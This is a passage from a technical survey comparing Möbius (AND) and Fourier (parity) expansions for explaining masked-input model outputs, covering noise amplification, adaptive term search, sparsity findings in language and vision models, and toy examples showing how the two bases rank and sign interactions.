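|---|---|---|
| Masks that switch it on | 0.1% | 34.9% |
| Its variance | 0.00098 | 0.227 |
| Variance of one additive part with the same effect | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| R² lost by omitting the AND beside that part | 0.004 | 0.716 |
| R² of the best additive fit to the AND alone | 0.010 | 0.595 |
| R² of the best fit with pairs | 0.054 | 0.892 |
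| R² of the best fit with triples | 0.171 | 0.980 |

The last three rows follow from the $p$-biased expansion, with $p$ matched to the masks. With the scaling in *A Lower Bound for the Fourier Entropy of Boolean Functions*, a switch at $p = 0.9$ has the value 1/3 for a kept part and −3 for a masked part, and the squares of the coefficients again measure each term's share of the average of $f^2$. For an AND of $k$ parts, the squared coefficient of a subset $S$ is

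$$p^{2k}\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{|S|}.$$

At $p = 0.5$, the squared coefficient is the same for every subset. At $p = 0.9$, it falls by a factor of nine with each additional part, so the low orders dominate. All 1,024 coefficients are still nonzero, but the 55 for single parts and pairs account for 89% of the variance. The ten-way parity also shifts toward low orders, with terms of order three or less explaining none of its variance at $p = 0.5$ and 48% at $p = 0.9$.

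Under light masking, a pairwise fit can reach an R² of 0.89 even when the model has a single interaction of order ten, the AND of ten parts. A researcher could easily conclude from that score that the model has no large higher-order interactions. However, the fit is good only near the intact input. The best additive fit at $p = 0.9$ predicts 0.74 for the intact input, where the AND equals 1, but −1.20 when five of the ten parts are masked, where the AND equals 0. Such masks make up only 0.15% of the sample, so they hardly affect the score.

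### How noise reaches the coefficients

Suppose now that each output contains an independent random error with variance $\sigma^2$. A Möbius coefficient of order $k$ adds and subtracts $2^k$ outputs, so the errors add up to a variance of $2^k\sigma^2$. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, prove this formula for both AND and OR interactions. A Fourier coefficient also adds and subtracts outputs, but it uses all $2^n$ of them and divides by $2^n$:

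$$\operatorname{Var}[a(S)] = 2^{|S|}\sigma^2, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[\hat f(S)] = \frac{\sigma^2}{2^n}.$$

With ten parts, the standard deviation of the error is $32\sigma$ for the highest-order Möbius coefficient and $\sigma/32$ for every Fourier coefficient. Comparing these errors alone exaggerates the difference between the bases, because the coefficients also differ in size. A ten-way AND with an effect of 1 has a Möbius coefficient of 1 and Fourier coefficients of size 1/1,024. For the full set of ten parts, the ratio of coefficient to error is therefore $1/(32\sigma)$ in both bases. Both coefficients come from the same alternating sum of 1,024 outputs, which the Fourier transform divides by 1,024.

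The Fourier basis has an advantage under noise when the model has more parts than the interaction. With 20 parts, the Möbius coefficient of the ten-way AND still depends on 1,024 outputs, while each Fourier coefficient is an average over more than a million. The signal-to-noise ratio of each Fourier coefficient therefore rises to $1/\sigma$, while that of the Möbius coefficient stays at $1/(32\sigma)$.

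Noise also distorts a ranking of Möbius coefficients by size. Suppose a model with ten parts has a constant true output and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The errors in its Möbius coefficients then have standard deviations of 0.07 at order one, 0.28 at order five and 1.6 at order ten, so a list of the largest coefficients would consist mostly of high-order interactions that do not exist. The errors in its Fourier coefficients have a standard deviation of 0.0016 at every order. Möbius errors also grow with order in measured data. In *The Context-Dependence of Mutations* (Poelwijk, Krishna and Ranganathan, 2016), the typical errors for four mutations in an ion channel are 0.26, 0.42, 0.60 and 0.81 kcal/mol for Möbius coefficients of orders one to four.

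Independent errors are an idealisation for a neural network, which may return the same output each time it runs on the same masked input. *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) describes a test that instead adds random noise to the input itself, which disturbs the outputs for many masks together. The variance of the Möbius coefficients still grew roughly exponentially with order. However, some of that variance may reflect real changes in the interactions, because a network can use different ones on a slightly different input.

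Chen and colleagues account for noise by fitting a small error term for each mask along with the interactions. They limit each term to 2% of the difference between the intact and fully masked outputs, but this still allows large changes in the coefficients. An order-ten coefficient combines 1,024 outputs, so if each output can move by 0.02, the coefficient can change by more than 20. A nearly exact fit can therefore still differ greatly in its high-order interactions. They also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task and found that the networks shared low-order interactions more often than high-order ones. Either noise or real high-order interactions specific to one network would produce this pattern.

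*Learning to Understand* gives a guarantee for its algorithm on noisy data, but it adds noise of equal variance to Möbius coefficients already computed from subsets of the outputs. This hides the problem that noise in the outputs would reach those coefficients with a variance that doubles at each order. *SPEX*, a later paper by the same group, reports that the algorithm fails in practice because the non-orthogonal Möbius basis amplifies noise. It uses the Fourier basis instead, from which ANDs can still be computed afterwards.

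Computing coefficients as alternating sums amplifies noise, but fitting them to many outputs can avoid this while still using ANDs. Suppose a model has 12 parts and no interactions above order three, so 299 coefficients determine all 4,096 outputs. Alternating sums compute the 299 Möbius coefficients from the 299 outputs with at most three parts kept. Adding these coefficients to predict the intact output gives an error with a standard deviation of $239\sigma$. A least-squares fit of the same 299 terms to all 4,096 outputs reduces the standard deviation to $0.27\sigma$ in either basis. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, simulated protein data with 12 sites and interactions up to order three. Their least-squares fits in the two bases were identical at every noise level, while alternating sums were much more sensitive to noise.

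Averaging each output over further random masking also reduces noise, but it weakens the interactions. Suppose that each kept part survives with probability $\lambda$. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* shows that this turns a $p$-biased building block into a multiple of the block for $p/\lambda$. In terms of the unscaled products,

$$\prod_{i \in S}(m_i-p) \;\longrightarrow\; \lambda^{|S|}\prod_{i \in S}\left(m_i-\frac{p}{\lambda}\right).$$

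With $\lambda = 0.9$, smoothing multiplies a term of order ten by 0.35. The smoothed model therefore has smaller high-order interactions than the original, and expanding it more precisely does not restore their original size.

### Overlapping ANDs and rare masks

A least-squares fit needs a list of terms to fit. With 1,000 parts there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible ANDs of order ten, so a researcher has to find the few that matter without trying them all. Compressed sensing does this for many problems by taking random measurements and searching for the shortest list of terms that fits them. Its standard guarantees require any small group of candidate terms to be nearly orthogonal. Parities meet this condition under uniform masks, but ANDs do not, because they overlap. Erginbas and colleagues show that changing the masks cannot easily fix this.

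They consider two nested ANDs, one over a set $A$ of $d-1$ parts and one over a set $B$ that contains $A$ and one more part. If masks keep each part with probability $p$, the cosine between the two ANDs is

$$\frac{p^d}{\sqrt{p^{d-1}\,p^d}} = \sqrt{p}.$$

This overlap is called coherence. The guarantees typically require it to be below about 0.41, which means $p$ must be at most 0.17. But the two ANDs differ only on masks that keep all of $A$ and remove the extra part. Such a mask has probability $p^{d-1}(1-p)$, so these masks almost never occur when $p$ is low.

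| Probability of keeping each part | Cosine between the two ANDs | Masks that switch on the ten-way AND | Masks that tell it from the nine-way AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 0.41 | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 in 2.9 | 1 in 26 |

At $p = 0.9$ the two ANDs are nearly the same function, but masks that separate them are as common as possible for this order. At $p = 0.17$ the ANDs are distinct enough for the guarantees, but it would take around ten million masks to see the difference once. If the limit on the cosine is fixed, the number of random masks needed grows exponentially with $d$.

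Two ANDs can be distinguished even when their coherence is high. Suppose the only candidates are the nine-way and ten-way ANDs, and a researcher fits both to 10,000 masks. The error in the ten-way coefficient has a standard deviation of $0.45\sigma$ at $p = 0.5$ and $0.05\sigma$ at $p = 0.9$, so the estimate is better at $p = 0.9$, where the two ANDs overlap more. But at $p = 0.9$ a standard method is no longer guaranteed to pick the right terms from a huge number of similar ones.

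Erginbas and colleagues conclude that the masks must be adaptive, with each choice depending on earlier outputs. Their argument applies to independent random masks and does not rule out carefully designed ones. In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues choose all their masks in advance, using designs from group testing, the study of how to find a few infected people by pooling blood samples. To do this, they have to assume that the nonzero terms lie at random positions. Real interactions may well cluster, since two words that interact are also likely to appear together in a larger interaction.

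### What an adaptive search costs

The adaptive algorithm of Erginbas and colleagues divides the Möbius terms into smaller and smaller groups and discards any group that sums to zero. It avoids rare masks by starting from the intact input, where every AND is on. It also subtracts the terms it has already identified so that they do not interfere with the rest of the search.

For $s$ ANDs of order at most $d$ among $n$ parts, the search needs on the order of $s\,d\log(n/d)$ model runs. Fourier methods can also find a short list of coefficients efficiently, with a number of runs proportional to the length of the list times $d\log n$. But $s$ separate ANDs of order $d$ have about $s\,2^d$ Fourier coefficients, so the list is no longer short. The table evaluates both formulas for 100 ANDs among 1,000 parts, using base-2 logarithms. It omits constant factors, so it shows how the number of runs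 grows rather than how many runs either method would take.

| Order of the ANDs | Fourier coefficients | $s\,2^d\,d\log n$ (Fourier) | $s\,d\log(n/d)$ (adaptive AND search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 8,000 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 3,200 | 160,000 | 3,800 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 10 million | 6,600 |

For pairs, the difference is small enough that constant factors could reverse it, but for ANDs of order ten it is a factor of about 1,500. The Fourier figures are for exact recovery. A method that only needs a high R² under uniform masks can stop much earlier if other effects dominate, but it will then miss the ANDs.

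Erginbas and colleagues prove, by counting the possible answers, that no deterministic algorithm can do much better than their adaptive search in the worst case. There are at least $(n/d)^d$ sets of order $d$, so identifying $s$ of them takes about $s\,d\log(n/d)$ bits of information. If the coefficients are whole numbers from 1 to $s$, each output is a whole number no larger than $s^2$ and supplies at most about $2\log s$ bits. Any such algorithm therefore needs on the order of $s\,d\log(n/d)/\log s$ runs, and the number the adaptive search uses is within a factor of $\log s$ of this.

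The fully adaptive search needs each output before it can choose the next mask, so it can't take advantage of hardware that runs many masks at once. A second version uses fixed groups of parts and processes all the remaining groups of terms together. It needs more runs, on the order of $s\,d^2\log n$, but only about $d^2\log n$ rounds, regardless of the number of ANDs.

Both versions assume that the coefficients in a group never cancel, and a simple OR breaks this assumption. Suppose that either of two words is enough to make a review negative, so that the score for "negative" is

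$$f(m) = m_1 + m_2 - m_1m_2.$$

The intact input scores 1. Masking the second word leaves the score at 1, so the algorithm rules out every term containing that word, discarding both $m_2$ and $-m_1m_2$. It returns $m_1$ alone, which wrongly predicts 0 when only the second word is present. If it masks the first word first, it returns $m_2$ instead. Erginbas and colleagues point out that coefficients drawn at random from a continuous range almost never cancel. But the coefficients of an OR are not random, and redundant words or components are common in the models researchers want to explain. The circuits and metabolic networks in their tests avoid the problem because every hyperedge has a coefficient of 1. They leave open whether an efficient algorithm could do without the assumption.

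The guarantees also require exact outputs. With noise, a group with no terms no longer sums to exactly zero, so the algorithm would need a threshold, which could discard real terms with small coefficients. A single isolated AND would avoid the variance of $2^k\sigma^2$, because the search computes its coefficient from the outputs along one path instead of all $2^k$ subsets. With many overlapping terms, errors in coefficients found early would carry over to later ones through the subtraction. Erginbas and colleagues suggest that noise-tolerant group testing could make the search robust, particularly in the version with fixed groups, but they leave this to future work.

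## Are trained models sparse, and in which basis?

Researchers have found short expansions of trained models in ANDs, parities, and mixtures of ANDs and ORs. Nearly all the large terms they report have low order, and a function of low degree has a fairly short expansion in all of these forms. These results are therefore good evidence that the tested models rely mostly on low-order interactions, but weak evidence for preferring the Fourier or the Möbius basis.

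### Möbius fits with about 20 inputs

In *Learning to Understand*, Kang and colleagues computed full Möbius transforms for ten inputs to each of three models: a set of boosted decision trees that diagnoses breast cancer from 20 measurements, a BERT-type language model that judges film reviews of 17 to 19 words, and another that answers multiple-choice questions about passages of 15 sentences. In every case, a few thousand coefficients brought R² close to 1. The full transform has 32,768 coefficients for the passages and 1,048,576 for the 20 measurements.

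That figure depends on how they chose the terms. Finding the best list of terms of a given length would mean trying an enormous number of lists, so they filled each list with the sets of lowest order, chose at random among sets of the same order, and fitted the coefficients by least squares over all masks. With 20 inputs there are 1,351 sets of order three or less and 6,196 of order four or less, so a few thousand terms include every interaction among up to three inputs and some of those among four.

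Such a list contains every subset of each set on it, so the curves would look identical in the Fourier basis. The experiment shows that low-order interactions account for these models' outputs. A list of individually chosen ANDs might be much shorter.

The same researchers also chose ANDs individually, using their sparse search followed by a lasso. These lists were up to twice as faithful as the same number of Shapley or Banzhaf values. On the passages the advantage was small, probably because one sentence usually contained the whole answer. Shapley and Banzhaf values score only single inputs, so this test shows that interactions are useful but does not compare ANDs with parities.

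### Fourier fits with up to 2,000 inputs

In *SPEX*, Kang and colleagues used parities to explain models on much longer inputs. They tested a small BERT-type model on film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP. HotpotQA questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and DROP questions require counting or arithmetic on a paragraph. They masked sentences in HotpotQA and words in DROP and the film reviews. The last column of the table gives the best result from methods that score each word or sentence separately.

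| Task | Parts | Fourier coefficients kept | R² | Best R² without interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 16–31 | 209 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Film reviews | 64–127 | 118 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 108 | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 32–63 | 77 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
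| DROP | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

For the longest reviews, the list has far fewer coefficients than the review has words, and it still beats the additive methods. The 82 coefficients are also only about $4 \times 10^{-302}$ of all possible ones, but this is less informative because an additive model with one weight per word would also use a tiny fraction.

The shortest reviews look much less sparse. The search kept 37% of all their coefficients on average to reach an R² of 1.00. But it does not minimise the number of terms, so fewer coefficients might have reached nearly the same R².

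R² falls along with the counts, so the lower counts do not mean that models treat long inputs more simply. The search sorts coefficients into 256 groups, three times over, and identifies a coefficient when it dominates its group. The number of groups stayed the same for every input length. Longer reviews have more possible coefficients per group, so the search can miss some that it would have found in a short review.

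The search also favours low orders by design. The researchers set the decoder to correct five errors, which they describe as an approximate bound on the order it can find. They chose five because most of the interactions had lower order. Everything the search missed, including all high-order parities, can show up only as unexplained variance. This is about 3% of the variance for reviews of 16 to 31 words and 42% for DROP paragraphs of 32 to 63 words.

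### Subsets of important sets

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of model runs about tenfold in *ProxySPEX* by using a further regularity, which they call a hierarchy. When a set of parts has a large Fourier coefficient, its subsets often do too.

They measured the direct subset rate on 20 film reviews of 256 to 512 words and on 20 captioned images. For the images they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and each image with its caption had 60 to 85 maskable parts. They ran the *SPEX* search with more and more masks until R² exceeded 0.9, then kept the $k$ sets with the largest coefficients. From each of these sets they removed one part at a time and checked what fraction of the resulting smaller sets were also among the $k$. The direct subset rate is the average of these fractions, and it stayed above 80% for every $k$ they tested.

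A list can have a high rate without any hierarchy among its interactions. Removing the only part of a single-part set leaves the empty set, so every single part scores 1 whenever the constant is on the list. For example, a list with the constant, 79 single words and 20 pairs that contain none of those words would score 80%.

Butler and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which rules out that extreme case. It counts the sets that one can build one part at a time without leaving the list. Nearly 100% passed, whereas all 20 pairs in the invented list would fail. On the strictest measure, which requires every subset to be on the list, the rate was still high but fell somewhat as the lists grew.

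ANDs and ORs would produce this pattern because they have a nonzero Fourier coefficient on every subset of their inputs, whereas a single parity has one only on the full set. This explanation is inferred from the algebra and is not a finding of *ProxySPEX*. The table shows the direct subset rate for some small functions, calculated over all their nonzero coefficients.

| Function | Sets with nonzero Fourier coefficients | Direct subset rate |
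|---|---|---|
| AND or OR of three parts | all eight subsets | 1 |
| Majority of three parts | empty set, single parts, triple | 0.80 |
| $-4m_1m_2 + 8m_1m_2m_3$ | {3}, {1,3}, {2,3}, {1,2,3} | 0.42 |
| Parity of three parts | the triple | 0 |

Two ANDs can thus partly cancel and break the hierarchy, and the majority function reaches 80% without any pairwise terms. The hierarchy makes lone high-order parities an unlikely description of these two models, but it does not show that their structure consists of ANDs.

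If the hierarchy in the Fourier basis is complete, meaning that every subset of each listed set is also listed, then converting the parities to ANDs adds no new sets. The same approximation therefore needs no more terms in the Möbius basis than in the Fourier basis, and it may need far fewer, since a single AND of several inputs expands into many parities. The measured hierarchy was incomplete, particularly for longer lists, so the Möbius list is not guaranteed to be as short, but it is still worth trying the conversion and counting the terms.

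*ProxySPEX* uses the hierarchy by fitting boosted trees to the masked outputs. Each tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, and a branch that has split on one part can form an interaction by splitting on another. *ProxySPEX* then extracts the trees' Fourier coefficients with the method of Gorji and colleagues and keeps the largest. The ensembles tested had up to 5,000 trees. By the limit given earlier, 5,000 trees of depth five could have about 5 million coefficients, yet keeping roughly 200 preserved the R² of the full tree expansion on both the reviews and the captioned images.

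### Attention heads in early and late layers

Butler and colleagues applied the same method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. They tested layers 1–3, 14–16 and 30–32 as separate groups. In each group of 96 heads, they zeroed a random subset 5,000 times, each time recording the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history.

They then divided the sum of squared Fourier coefficients among single heads, interactions within a layer and interactions across layers. Interactions accounted for a much larger share of this sum in the later layers, and the increase was largest for interactions within a layer. The fitted interactions also helped with pruning. At every tested number of retained heads, the heads that *ProxySPEX* selected gave higher accuracy on the 111 remaining questions than those selected by an additive fit or the best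 of 5,000 random subsets.

The way the researchers rescaled attention outputs could itself create interactions within a layer. After zeroing heads, they multiplied the layer's combined attention output by the total number of heads divided by the number kept. A head's contribution therefore doubles when half of the heads in its layer are missing, even if the heads' contributions would otherwise just add up. They used the same rescaling in all three groups, so it does not by itself explain the increase with depth. Uniform masks remove about half the heads in a group, so the result describes a heavily damaged model and may not hold when only a few heads are removed.

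### Three conditions for few ANDs

Ren and colleagues tried to prove that trained networks have few large Möbius coefficients. Let $\bar u(k)$ be the average output over all masks that keep exactly $k$ of the $n$ parts, minus the output with everything masked. They assume three conditions:

1. No interaction has an order above some number $M$, which is smaller than $n$.
2. The average output never falls as the mask keeps more parts: $\bar u(k') \le \bar u(k)$ whenever $k' \le k$.
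3. Masking does not reduce the output too steeply: for some positive constant $p$,

$$\bar u(k') \ge \left(\frac{k'}{k}\right)^p \bar u(k) \quad \text{whenever } k' \le k.$$

The proof starts by bounding these averages. The third condition, with $k'=1$, gives $\bar u(k) \le k^p\,\bar u(1)$, and the second ensures that no average is negative. Each average is a weighted sum of the total effects at each order, because a mask that keeps $k$ parts switches on a known fraction of the ANDs of each order. Bounds on the averages therefore bound the totals, which the researchers show are of order $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the function.

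If effects do not cancel too much, a limit on their sum also limits how many of them can be large. Suppose the third-order effects sum to 6, and this is half the sum of their absolute values. The absolute values then sum to 12, so at most 120 effects can have an absolute value of 0.1 or more. If the effects cancel almost completely, the same sum allows a very large number of them to be that large, and the limit is of little use.

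Simple functions show how much the conditions exclude. The table uses ten inputs and $M = 9$.

| Function | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Nonconstant Möbius terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two inputs | yes | yes | no | 1 |
| The same AND plus a third input | yes | yes | yes, with $p = 1.55$ | 2 |
| OR of nine inputs | yes | yes | yes, with $p = 1$ | 511 |
| Exclusive or of two inputs | yes | no | yes, with $p = 1$ | 3 |
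| Exclusive or of all ten inputs | no | no | no | 1,023 |

The conditions are not necessary for sparsity. An AND of two inputs has the shortest possible Möbius expansion but fails the third condition, because its average rises from 0 with one input kept to 1/45 with two, and no value of $p$ allows a rise from exactly zero. Adding an input with its own effect is enough to satisfy the conditions.

The parity of all ten inputs fails the conditions, as the theory intends, because its output alternates as the mask keeps more inputs. The OR of nine inputs meets every condition but has 511 nonconstant coefficients, all of size 1. The theorem allows this because $\delta$ can be large when the totals at different orders cancel, and an OR's coefficients are positive at odd orders and negative at even ones. Ren and colleagues list high-order ORs as an exception and suggest treating each as a single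 concept, but they say that such ORs violate the first condition. An OR of nine inputs does not violate it when $M$ is just below $n$. The first condition reliably excludes high-order ORs only when $M$ is well below $n$.

The conditions also depend on the baseline, because both averages start from the fully masked input. For example, the earlier model that multiplies two numbers, explained for the input (2, 3), meets the second and third conditions with a baseline of (1, 1), with $p$ about 1.74. With a baseline of (0, 0), the model is a lone AND and fails the third condition. With (−2, −3), it is a parity and fails the second. Ren and colleagues argue that sparsity comes from the task and not from the network's architecture, but the choice of baseline also contributes.

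### Counts of AND and OR interactions

The researchers checked their conditions on three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters and 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. They masked ten words per sentence, which gives 1,024 possible interactions, and set $M$ to 9. They counted a Möbius coefficient as large if its absolute value was at least 5% of the largest absolute value.

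| Model | Sentences meeting condition 2 | Large Möbius coefficients, mean ± standard deviation | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.9% | 29 ± 52 | 198 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.5% | 51 ± 40 | 293 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.5% | 30 ± 26 | 184 |

The fitted values of $p$ were around 0.9 to 1.5. Sentences that failed the second condition had more large coefficients, averaging between 43 and 80, but still a small fraction of the 1,024 coefficients. The proof does not cover those sentences, so their expansions must be short for some other reason.

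These counts do not measure fit. In LLaMA-7B, about 973 coefficients fall below the threshold of 5% of the largest. If they were all just under it and had the same sign, their sum on the intact input would be almost 49 times the largest coefficient. Real coefficients are mostly much smaller and partly cancel, but only a measure such as R² can show how much accuracy is lost by keeping only the short list.

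The same line of research now uses both ANDs and ORs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, restate the three conditions and examine newer models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They extracted interactions from 20 inputs for each of four model-dataset pairs. A few interactions were large, and the great majority were close to zero.

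Part of this sparsity comes from the method. Ten words have 1,024 possible ANDs and 1,024 possible ORs but only 1,024 outputs, so many different combinations reproduce the outputs exactly, and the researchers look for the sparsest one. A short AND–OR list is therefore weaker evidence about the model than an equally short list in one fixed basis, though it is still a useful description.

Their main experiment followed the interactions during supervised fine-tuning, in which a trained model learns from example answers. In roughly the first 1,000 steps, the models lost many interactions, mostly high-order ones, whose positive and negative effects almost completely cancelled. The remaining interactions were mostly low-order. In most cases, more than half of their total strength came from interactions that also appeared in a different language model with the same sign. As training continued, new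 high-order interactions appeared and again largely cancelled, while the gap between training and test loss widened.

Before fine-tuning, these models had many interactions of the kind for which Ren and colleagues' bound is weakest. Zhang and colleagues interpret them as noise the models learned. Some may instead come from the calculation, since alternating sums amplify small irregularities in the outputs. Repeating the analysis with a regularised fit would help separate the two explanations.

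### Low degree and the scarcity of parities

Low degree explains why such different methods all find short lists. It limits the number of coefficients in either basis and keeps a short list fairly short after conversion to the other basis. For example, 82 parities of order five or less become at most 2,624 ANDs, and far fewer if they form a hierarchy.

This argument holds only if the higher-order terms are absent, and a high R² only shows that they contribute little variance. Suppose a model contains a parity of ten inputs with a weight of 0.01. If the outputs have variance 1, leaving the parity out lowers R² by 0.0001. In the Möbius basis, the same parity adds a coefficient of 10.24 for the full set of ten inputs. A model can therefore be well approximated by low-order parities and still have large high-order Möbius coefficients.

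High-order parities are also difficult to learn. Butler and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Hahn and Rofin that a transformer whose output is sensitive to many parts of its input, with parity as the extreme case, occupies an isolated point in weight space. Slightly different weights no longer compute the same function, so training is unlikely to settle there.

Sensitivity limits order in a precise way. For a rule with outputs of +1 and −1, the average number of inputs that would change the output if flipped is

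$$\sum_S |S|\,\hat f(S)^2.$$

The squared coefficients add up to 1, so the average number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped equals the average order of the parities, weighted by squared coefficient. If that number is two, parities of order ten or more can account for at most 20% of the sum of squared coefficients. For a single parity of ten inputs, the number is ten.

A second obstacle is that a lone parity has no lower-order terms for a network to learn first. Butler and colleagues cite research by Abbe and others on how networks learn high-order terms by building on lower-order ones. An AND has these lower-order terms, because each of its inputs alone helps slightly in predicting the output. For a parity of five inputs, knowing any four doesn't help predict the output.

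The trees in *ProxySPEX* have the same difficulty. A tree chooses each split by how much it reduces the error, and for a parity of five inputs the first four splits bring no reduction. *ProxySPEX* tests this on a synthetic function made of ten randomly chosen parities of order five. Boosted trees did poorly on it, but when the function also included every subset of those ten sets, the trees did much better than the other models tried. A good fit is therefore evidence of a hierarchy, while a poor fit could mean that the model contains parities the trees cannot find.

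These results do not rule out parities in the value function of a trained model. Hahn and Rofin consider changes to the input, whereas a value function records what happens when a baseline replaces part of it, and the multiplication example shows that a baseline alone can create a parity. Their obstacle also applies to computing the answer in one pass, whereas a model that writes out its reasoning can keep a running parity and combine only two values at each step. The language models in the sparsity measurements had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers mostly scored fixed answers, so these measurements are weak evidence about larger models that reason at length.

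### Why the results do not rank the bases

The studies differ in almost everything that affects the length of a list:

| Study | Output explained | Replacement for a masked part | Terms kept | Evidence of sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, *Learning to Understand* | Probability or logit | Average over the data, or a token | ANDs of lowest order | R² over all masks |
| Kang and colleagues, *SPEX* | Logit or log-probability of the answer | Unknown-word token | Parities that the search finds | R² on 10,000 random masks |
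| Butler and colleagues | Logit, answer score or image–text loss | Token or blank image patch | Largest parities in fitted trees | R² on 1,000 random masks |
| Ren and colleagues | Log-odds of the correct class | Baseline values | ANDs above 5% of the largest | Number of terms |
| Zhang and colleagues | Log-odds of the target text | Baseline vector | Sparsest mixture of ANDs and ORs | Sorted sizes |

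*Learning to Understand* and *SPEX* report R² values with the same definition, although the values describe different models, inputs and lists. The formula in the main text of *Learning to Understand* omits the mean, but the formula in its appendix, for the plotted results, subtracts it, as *SPEX* does.

*SPEX* comes closest to a direct comparison. It fits parities and ANDs to the same masked outputs and says, without giving figures, that a lasso on parities typically gives a higher R² than the usual regressions on ANDs. It tentatively attributes this to the properties of the Fourier transform, but the regressions also differed in other ways. One AND method used a ridge penalty, which shrinks coefficients without removing them, and another gave extra weight to masks that keep very few or nearly all of the parts. A different penalty or weighting can change R² even when both bases could represent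 the same functions.

The benchmark also includes AND fits with every term up to a fixed order. For HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, fitting all ANDs up to order three takes between 697 and 4,992 terms and reached an R² of 0.72. The *SPEX* search reached 0.67 with an average of 96 parities. A short list can therefore come close to a complete one, but a short list of selected ANDs might have done equally well.

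A fair test would take one table of outputs, select the best terms separately in each basis, and plot R² against the number of terms. Kang and colleagues computed the output under every mask for their models with 15 to 20 inputs, so this comparison would require no new model runs.

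## What do the two bases report about the same model?

Three example models read the same three words but combine them differently. The first outputs 8 if the mask keeps all three words (8·AND), the second if it keeps at least one (8·OR), and the third if it keeps an odd number (8·XOR). Otherwise they output 0.

| Words kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8·AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 8·OR | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
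| 8·XOR | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

All three models give 8 for the intact input and 0 for the fully masked one. Shapley values cannot tell them apart, because each model treats its words alike and every word receives 8/3. The expansions can. By the same symmetry, one number per order describes each of them:

| Model | Basis | Constant | Each word | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8·AND | Möbius | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
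| | Flipped Möbius | 8 | −8 | 8 | −8 |
| | Fourier | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 8·OR | Möbius | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| | Flipped Möbius | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| | Fourier | 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 8·XOR | Möbius | 0 | 8 | −16 | 32 |
| | Flipped Möbius | 8 | −8 | 16 | −32 |
| | Fourier | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

The three rows for a model predict the same output for every mask. With two words kept, for example, the rows for 8·XOR give 8 + 8 − 16, 8 − 8 and 4 − 4, all equal to 0. But the number and size of the coefficients depend on the basis. 8·AND has one nonzero Möbius coefficient, on the triple, but seven nonconstant Fourier coefficients of size 1. 8·XOR has one nonzero Fourier coefficient besides the constant, of size 4, but seven Möbius coefficients, the largest of which is four times the model's highest output.

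In the Fourier basis, the nonconstant coefficients of 8·AND and 8·OR all have the same size and differ only in the sign of the pairs. A chart of their sizes or squares therefore cannot show whether the model needs all three words or just one. *HullProbe* (2026), which measures how ship classifiers rely on parts of a vessel, adds up the squared coefficients at each order and divides by the total variance, and reports a share of 0.63 for single parts. The same calculation gives 3/7 for single words, 3/7 for pairs and 1/7 for the triple for both 8·AND and 8·OR.

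### Which interaction comes first?

Suppose that a fourth word adds 3 to the first model on its own:

$$f(m) = 3m_4 + 8m_1m_2m_3.$$

The triple comes first in a Möbius list, with a coefficient of 8, against 3 for the fourth word. In a Fourier list the fourth word comes first, with a coefficient of size 1.5, followed by seven coefficients of size 1. A reader might therefore conclude from the Möbius list that the model relies mainly on a combination of words, or from the Fourier list that it relies mainly on a single word.

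Rescaling the Fourier coefficients can reverse the order again, even though the basis stays the same. Multiplying each coefficient by $(-2)^{|S|}$ gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the average interaction within $S$ over all states of the other parts. In the four-word model, the triple then scores 8, each pair within it 4, the fourth word 3 and each of the other words 2. A top-ten list based on a Fourier transform is ambiguous without the scale.

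*Spectral Explainer*, the PyPI package for the *SPEX* method, offers seven kinds of score, including Fourier, Möbius and Banzhaf. The shapiq library also includes *SPEX*, but by default it reports k-SII scores up to order two, which spread higher-order effects over pairs and single parts. For 8·XOR, the exact k-SII scores of order two are 8/3 for each word and 0 for each pair, the same as for a model that adds 8/3 for each word present.

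### What does the sign of an interaction mean?

A pair of words in these models has only two contexts, because the third word is either masked or kept. The table gives the pair's interaction in each context.

| Model | Third word masked | Third word kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8·AND | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 8·OR | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| 8·XOR | −16 | 16 | 0 |

The first column is the pair's Möbius coefficient, the second its flipped Möbius coefficient, and the third four times its Fourier coefficient. The same pair in 8·XOR therefore has a negative, positive or zero interaction depending on the column. The Fourier coefficient is zero only because two strong interactions cancel, while each Möbius coefficient leaves out one of the contexts.

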